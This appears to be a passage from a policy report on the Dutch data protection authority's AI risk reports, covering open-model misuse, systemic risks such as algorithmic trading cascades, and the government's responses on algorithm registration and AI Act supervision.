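The reasoning behind the second effect is sound. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and block an account. Once someone has downloaded a model, the provider can do none of this, and a skilled user can often remove the model's built-in refusals.

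As open models catch up with closed ones, a company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking gains less time before a similar model is available to everyone. The AP gave no figure for how much harm people have done with open models, so its expectation is plausible but largely unmeasured.

The first effect is easier to observe. In its vision, the AP reports that running generative AI in-house is becoming more popular for sensitive applications, and mentions open European models such as the Swiss Apertus. For a hospital or ministry worried about depending on an American company, being able to run a model in-house may outweigh the added risk of misuse by others.

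### How a fault becomes a systemic risk

The second chapter of RAN 6 covers systemic risks, which threaten society as a whole and not only individuals. The AP's central idea is that a manageable risk can become systemic when many organisations depend on the same supplier or use algorithms that react in the same way. This can also happen when sectors are so closely connected that one failure causes the next, or when AI models are trained on AI output, so that small errors accumulate.

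The AP's best example is algorithmic trading. On 10 October 2025, after news about trade relations between the United States and China, cryptocurrencies lost about 7 billion dollars in value in 40 minutes, almost half of it in the first minute, which is too fast for people to react. Algorithms sold because the price was falling, and their sales pushed it down further, which triggered other algorithms to sell.

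A simplified market shows why similarity between trading algorithms matters. Suppose an asset costs 100 and ten algorithms trade in it. Each sells once, when the price reaches its own threshold, and each sale lowers the price by 1. The thresholds are 98, 97, 96 and so on down to 89. If bad news pushes the price to 98, the first algorithm sells and the price drops to 97, which triggers the second. This continues until all ten have sold and the price is 88. If the thresholds are instead three points apart, at 98, 95, 92 and so on, the first sale lowers the price to 97 and no other algorithm sells.

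No single algorithm in this market is faulty. A firm that tests only its own algorithm will find that it moves the price by 1 per cent, which seems harmless. A stress test of the whole market would show that the price can fall to 99 without further effect, but that a fall to 98 causes a crash. It could also show where to put a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading after a steep fall. Such a pause ended the New York flash crash of May 2010, which the AP also describes.

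The trading example also supports the AP's criticism of the law. The AI Act uses computing power to identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but a trading algorithm can cause a crash with very little computing power. This risk may become more important, because the Dutch financial markets supervisor (AFM) expects asset managers to use AI more to improve their trading strategies (*AI in Nederlandse assetmanagementsector*, 2026).

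Faults can spread through shared digital infrastructure in a similar way. An attacker who finds a weakness in one supplier's software can reach its customers through a cloud platform or AI component they all use, so even an organisation with good security can lose service. AI helps attackers find such weaknesses and exploit many of them at once. A stress test for this risk would switch off one supplier and record which services fail and whether their backups run on the same supplier.

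The AP is less careful with its example of how such dependence allows political pressure. In RAN 6 it writes that the International Criminal Court in The Hague can perform only basic tasks after American sanctions. In its vision, dated the same month, it writes that Microsoft switched off one court employee's email account. The first claim is much bigger than the second, which is enough to show the danger.

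In the AP's last example, agents that manage cloud infrastructure all respond to a disruption by redistributing computing capacity at the same time. If one data centre slows down, for instance, every agent moves its work to the same alternative, which then becomes overloaded too. The agents move the work again, and services fail in several sectors before anyone understands what is happening. The AP therefore wants designers to simulate such chain reactions in advance, build in stop mechanisms and require a human decision at critical points. However, a person who must approve every step may be too slow to prevent an ordinary outage.

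The AP writes that "such scenarios are not hypothetical" because the technology is developing quickly. That makes a cascade possible but doesn't show that one has happened. The trading crashes the AP describes did take place, whereas events have neither confirmed nor refuted its warning about agents. Stress tests could provide earlier evidence, but they require someone who can see the whole system. The AP calls on ministries, supervisors and policymakers to work on this together, without saying which body should run the tests.

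## What have parliament and government done with the report?

Members of parliament have mainly used the RAN to put questions to the government. Ministers have thanked the AP for it, accepted the advice that required little of them and postponed most of the rest. The AP's three largest demands were a national master plan for AI, compulsory registration of government algorithms and well-funded supervision of the AI Act. There is no sign that the government had fully met any of them by December 2026.

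### The Senate's questions about RAN 1

Two committees of the Senate (Eerste Kamer) discussed the first edition on 14 November 2023. Three weeks later they sent the junior minister for digitalisation 44 questions from five parliamentary groups and asked for an answer within four weeks if possible. The answer took four months, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the official record of the exchange.

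The AP had warned against using new AI applications, such as facial recognition and fraud detection, before anyone had assessed the risks to fundamental rights. GroenLinks-PvdA senators asked whether the government took this warning seriously and how it would prevent such use. The government said yes and referred to its previous answer, which mostly lists European laws and policy documents. Elsewhere it promised a human rights test for all new high-risk systems. For risky algorithms already in use, it pointed to measures such as the register and said that an algorithm could be stopped if it turned out to have very undesirable effects, as had happened at DUO. Stopping an algorithm at that point is a weaker safeguard than testing it before use, because people may already have been harmed.

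D66, a liberal party, asked whether the AP needed broader powers, since the report covers more than personal data. The government saw no need at the time. It considered the AP sufficiently equipped to supervise algorithms that process personal data, including many of the most consequential ones, and noted that more than twenty supervisors already shared oversight of algorithms more broadly. Volt, another party, asked which sectors lacked their own supervisor, and the government passed the question to the AP.

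GroenLinks-PvdA also wanted every government decision to mention any algorithm involved, as in France. The government said it would look into adding a reference to the register in some decisions. It had also just opened a consultation on algorithms in administrative law, which it closed in the second half of 2025 by stressing the importance of transparency. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens complains in RAN 6 that the government set out no concrete next steps.

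The exchange shows that senators read the report, but not that the report changed much. For example, the PVV asked what the police had done about possible bias in CAS, their system for predicting crime. The government answered that the police now routinely checked for bias. It credited this to the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose 2022 criticism the AP had only cited in RAN 1.

### Democratic control in municipalities

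In February 2025 the AP presented its research from RAN 3 to the Senate in a position paper for an introductory meeting with supervisors. *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* describes how elected representatives could keep control of the algorithms their government uses. Under this approach, a municipal council sets limits on the use of algorithms, and the municipality stays within them and tells the council which algorithms it uses. The local audit office, the ombudsman and journalists investigate independently and report what they find, so that the council can adjust the limits.

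This arrangement fails at the first step if the municipality doesn't know which algorithms it uses. The AP surveyed 85 municipal organisations and found that many had a limited view of their own algorithms. Many estimated that they used only a few, but weren't sure how many. The Netherlands had 342 municipalities at the time, and organisations that take the subject seriously may have been more likely to respond, so municipalities overall could know less than the survey suggests.

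Outside checks were rare too. Fewer than one in ten local audit offices had investigated the use of algorithms in the previous five years. More than half of the 35 offices in the study considered themselves competent to do so, but many can afford only one or two investigations a year on any subject, so examining an algorithm may mean dropping a study of youth care or housing.

Until recently, municipalities had treated algorithms as a matter of efficiency, which may explain why councils heard so little about them. The AP argues that choices about algorithms are political. If a municipality uses a model to choose which benefit recipients get a home visit, for instance, the model's developer takes over part of a judgment that used to belong to officials answerable to the council. Councillors named a lack of priority and knowledge as obstacles.

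Most of the AP's advice to the Senate amounts to asking for more knowledge, staff, money, openness and time, which is hard to dispute or enforce. The exception is its call for compulsory audits of risky algorithms, including those that fall outside the AI Act. The AP also warned senators not to expect the Act to solve the problem, because it doesn't regulate when representatives must be involved or what they must be told.

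Six months later, the government said it wanted common, auditable standards for government AI where possible, but it did not promise compulsory audits. It presented this aim as a follow-up to the AP's advice on European standards and as part of its own digital strategy.

### The cabinet's reply to RAN 4

The AP published RAN 4 on 12 February 2025, and in April the lower house's digital affairs committee asked the cabinet to respond. *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) shows that officials submitted a draft for signature on 14 July. The interior ministry's junior minister sent the reply on 21 August, after the AP had published RAN 5.

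The interior ministry's reply, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), goes through the AP's conclusions one by one.

| The AP's point in RAN 4 | The cabinet's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Include European standards in the government's guide to using algorithms | Takes the point to heart | Accepted |
| Registration is progressing too slowly | Central government will register all high-risk AI by the end of 2025; the cabinet is exploring whether a legal duty is desirable | Partly accepted, duty postponed |
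| More research is needed on chatbots as therapists | Nobody is researching this specifically; a subsidy supports the validation of language models in healthcare | Not taken up |
| Organisations need a broader approach and more knowledge of AI | Agrees, and points to courses and guidance for civil servants | Accepted |
| Supervisors are stepping up preparations for the AI Act | Parliament will hear more about supervision in the autumn | Postponed |

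The cabinet's answer on chatbots is its weakest. It pointed to the AI Act's transparency rules, which may stop an app from posing as a human therapist but won't make it refer a user in crisis to professional help. It also discussed the conditions under which the government buys AI, but these don't affect companion apps that teenagers download themselves.

Policy on children moved closer to the AP's position in 2025, although the link with the RAN is unclear. The lower house adopted a motion for a European ban on polarising and addictive design in social media, and the government advised parents to keep children off social media until they are 15. But the AP points out in RAN 6 that this advice doesn't cover chatbots or companion apps, which the AP had tested for RAN 4.

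At the end of the reply, the junior minister called the AP's reports a good gauge that allows the cabinet to adjust policy where necessary, but the letter contains few adjustments. The AP seems to have had more success with advice on specific questions. This makes sense, since such advice gives a ministry a definite decision to make, whereas an edition of the RAN contains dozens of observations addressed to many organisations. In the reply, the junior minister acknowledged that the government's provisional position on generative AI of December 2023 was partly based on AP advice. According to a later government letter, the cabinet had also promised to act on the AP's advice about automated selection tools.

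No comparable cabinet response to RAN 5 or RAN 6 had been found by early December 2026, though one may exist, perhaps as part of a letter on a wider subject.

### The master plan

In RAN 2 the AP urged the government to draw up a national master plan for AI. It repeated the call to the Senate in February 2025, naming the plan *Nationaal Deltaplan AI* in reference to the works that protect the Netherlands from the sea. The AP argued that AI affects every sector, so separate policies for each would not be enough.

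On 4 July 2025 the government published the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, which resembles what the AP had called for. The strategy covers the whole of government, and AI is one of its main pillars. The cabinet mentions it several times in its reply to RAN 4 but never presents it as an answer to the AP's call. The government and the AP may have arrived at similar ideas independently.

The strategy also differs from what the AP wanted. In RAN 6, the AP writes that the strategy strongly promotes wider use of AI and that other goals could overshadow responsible use. It criticises the lack of attention to people who benefit less from digitalisation, such as older people and those with little education or a low income.

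In RAN 6, the AP recommends that the new cabinet speed up work on supervision, keep paying attention to responsible use and make registration compulsory. These three recommendations do not include the master plan. This may be a wiser approach, because a government can publish a plan without changing much, while anyone can check whether a registration law exists.

### Compulsory registration

The lower house had already adopted a motion for a compulsory register in its 2021–22 session, before the AP took on its algorithm task. In December 2023 the government cited RAN 1's recommendation to make registration compulsory for high-risk applications. The citation appears in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter about the AP's algorithm work.

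The government's commitment then weakened. In April 2024 it told the Senate that it was examining how to make the register compulsory. By August 2025 a different cabinet was exploring whether a compulsory register was desirable. According to RAN 6, the cabinet finished exploring the question later that year by listing what it was already doing without a legal duty.

Its deadlines also became less ambitious. In 2024 the government said that by 2025 the register would contain at least the high-risk and "impactful" algorithms. Impactful algorithms include simpler systems that have legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies them. In August 2025 the end-of-year deadline covered only high-risk AI, and the cabinet referred to separate plans from each ministry for the rest.

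One argument for keeping registration voluntary is that the register grew from more than 235 algorithms in December 2023 to about 700 in February 2025, although registration was not legally required. The register also includes some very sensitive systems. The police have registered CAS and their facial recognition system CATCH, and the child protection board has registered a model that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

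The AP replies that many municipalities have still registered nothing, and that requiring registration for certain types of algorithm would improve the register's quality as well as its size. Only 25 of the 700 algorithms were listed as high-risk AI. The AP links this to uncertainty about what counts as an AI system, so a requirement would work only if organisations also knew how to classify their algorithms.

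Progress in central government has been slow. Between 11 July and 21 November 2025, the number of registered algorithms from ministries and their agencies rose by only 33, to 232. At that rate, the total would reach 370, the number that ministries had identified for the AI Act, around June 2027. Registering all 370 could take longer, because the register also accepts simple algorithms and some of the 232 may not be among the 370. The AP doesn't say in this comparison how many of the 370 are high-risk, so it is unclear from these figures whether ministries met their deadline for those.

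The number of registered algorithms varies widely between organisations. The Ministry of Economic Affairs counted 19 among ten organisations in its field. Ten of the algorithms came from the agency that handles business subsidies, while five organisations had none. One of those five was the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), which together with the AP advised the government on supervising AI. An organisation with no entries may have nothing that needs registering.

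A more serious objection is that fraudsters could study a published selection model and adapt their behaviour. The government therefore allows organisations to leave out sensitive indicators or, if necessary, the whole algorithm, provided they can justify it. This risk justifies exceptions, but not making registration voluntary. A law could require organisations to register a model's existence and purpose while letting them keep its indicators secret.

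In 2024 the government told the Senate that 9 per cent of the population had heard of the register and that its website had 400 to 500 visitors a week. The government declined to run a public campaign at that stage, because people might look for an algorithm that affected them and not find it. Supervisors, journalists and councillors can still use a register on behalf of people who never visit it.

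In RAN 6 the AP asked for a registration duty in the new coalition agreement. There was no sign of such a law by December 2026. The AI Act will require registration of high-risk AI in a European database, but this won't cover algorithms outside the Act's definition of AI, which may include many of the tax authority's older selection models.

### Supervision of the AI Act

The government asked the AP and the RDI early on how the Netherlands should organise supervision, and received their final advice at the end of 2024. The AP probably had its greatest influence on the subject through this advice rather than through the RAN. Eight months later, the cabinet was still working out the design of the supervision. It also intended to let supervisors calculate the costs based on an implementing law it had not yet finished.

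When the AP completed RAN 6 in February 2026, there was still no implementation law, and the AP had no funding to prepare for its new tasks that year. The AP called it unwise to invest in an AI factory without also investing in the supervision that should keep AI use responsible. The government put the implementation bill out for consultation in April 2026. After consultation, a Dutch bill still has to go to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, and pass both houses of parliament, so this one had little chance of becoming law by August 2026, when most of the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply.

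The EU has since postponed the compulsory test that organisations must carry out before using certain high-risk systems. It now applies from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, as Monterie reported. The AP opposed a pause because organisations would feel less urgency to prepare and because uncertainty can also hold back innovation. It agrees that the technical standards are late, and supporters of a delay can argue that companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet.

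Both arguments have merit, and the extra time will help only if governments and standards bodies use it. The Netherlands had already missed deadlines for appointing supervisors before the European Commission proposed the postponement, so the proposal doesn't fully explain the Dutch delay. The RAN does not appear to have made the government act faster, although the AP lowered its rating of supervision in two editions in a row.

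### The AP's money and its critics

The AP is asking partly for its own budget when it asks the cabinet to invest in supervisors. Its statement in RAN 6 that funding is inadequate is hard to assess because the recommendation gives no amount.

The government planned to increase the DCA's budget from 1 million euros in 2023 to 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. The RAN probably had little influence on this increase, since the ministry had already promised a plan for expansion in December 2022, before the first edition. The AP's complaint in RAN 6 is about a separate task, supervising the AI Act.

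The cut of 3.1 million euros that Monterie reported for 2027 is about 5 per cent of the AP's total budget and almost as large as the DCA's planned annual budget. The AP will have less room to take on extra algorithm work from its general funds, even if the DCA itself doesn't bear the cut.

The civil rights groups Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom want the AP to use its existing powers more. In July 2026 they wrote to its new chair, Geert Potjewijd, that the time for raising awareness was over. Their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) argues that organisations know their legal duties but refuse to change despite repeated scandals. The letter doesn't mention the RAN, but the criticism applies to it, because the report works mainly by making people aware of risks.

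An organisation can be open about a system and still use it unlawfully. In RAN 6, for example, the AP welcomes the registration of CATCH, the police's facial recognition system, but the two groups accuse the police of using facial recognition without following privacy rules.

The AP can answer that the DCA's task is to warn about risks and coordinate supervisors, and that other parts of the AP enforce the law, as the fines for the tax authority show. It can also say that it still lacks powers and money under the AI Act. This is a good defence where the Act is the only applicable law, but it is weaker for police databases and selection models that process personal data, because existing privacy law already lets the AP order organisations to stop unlawful processing.

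The two groups may underestimate how much organisations still have to learn. In RAN 6 the AP cites research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that many people in sectors with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or limit the risks systematically. Guidance would help them, but it would do much less in the cases the letter describes, in which the police admitted in legal proceedings that they had processed data unlawfully and then left the records in place.
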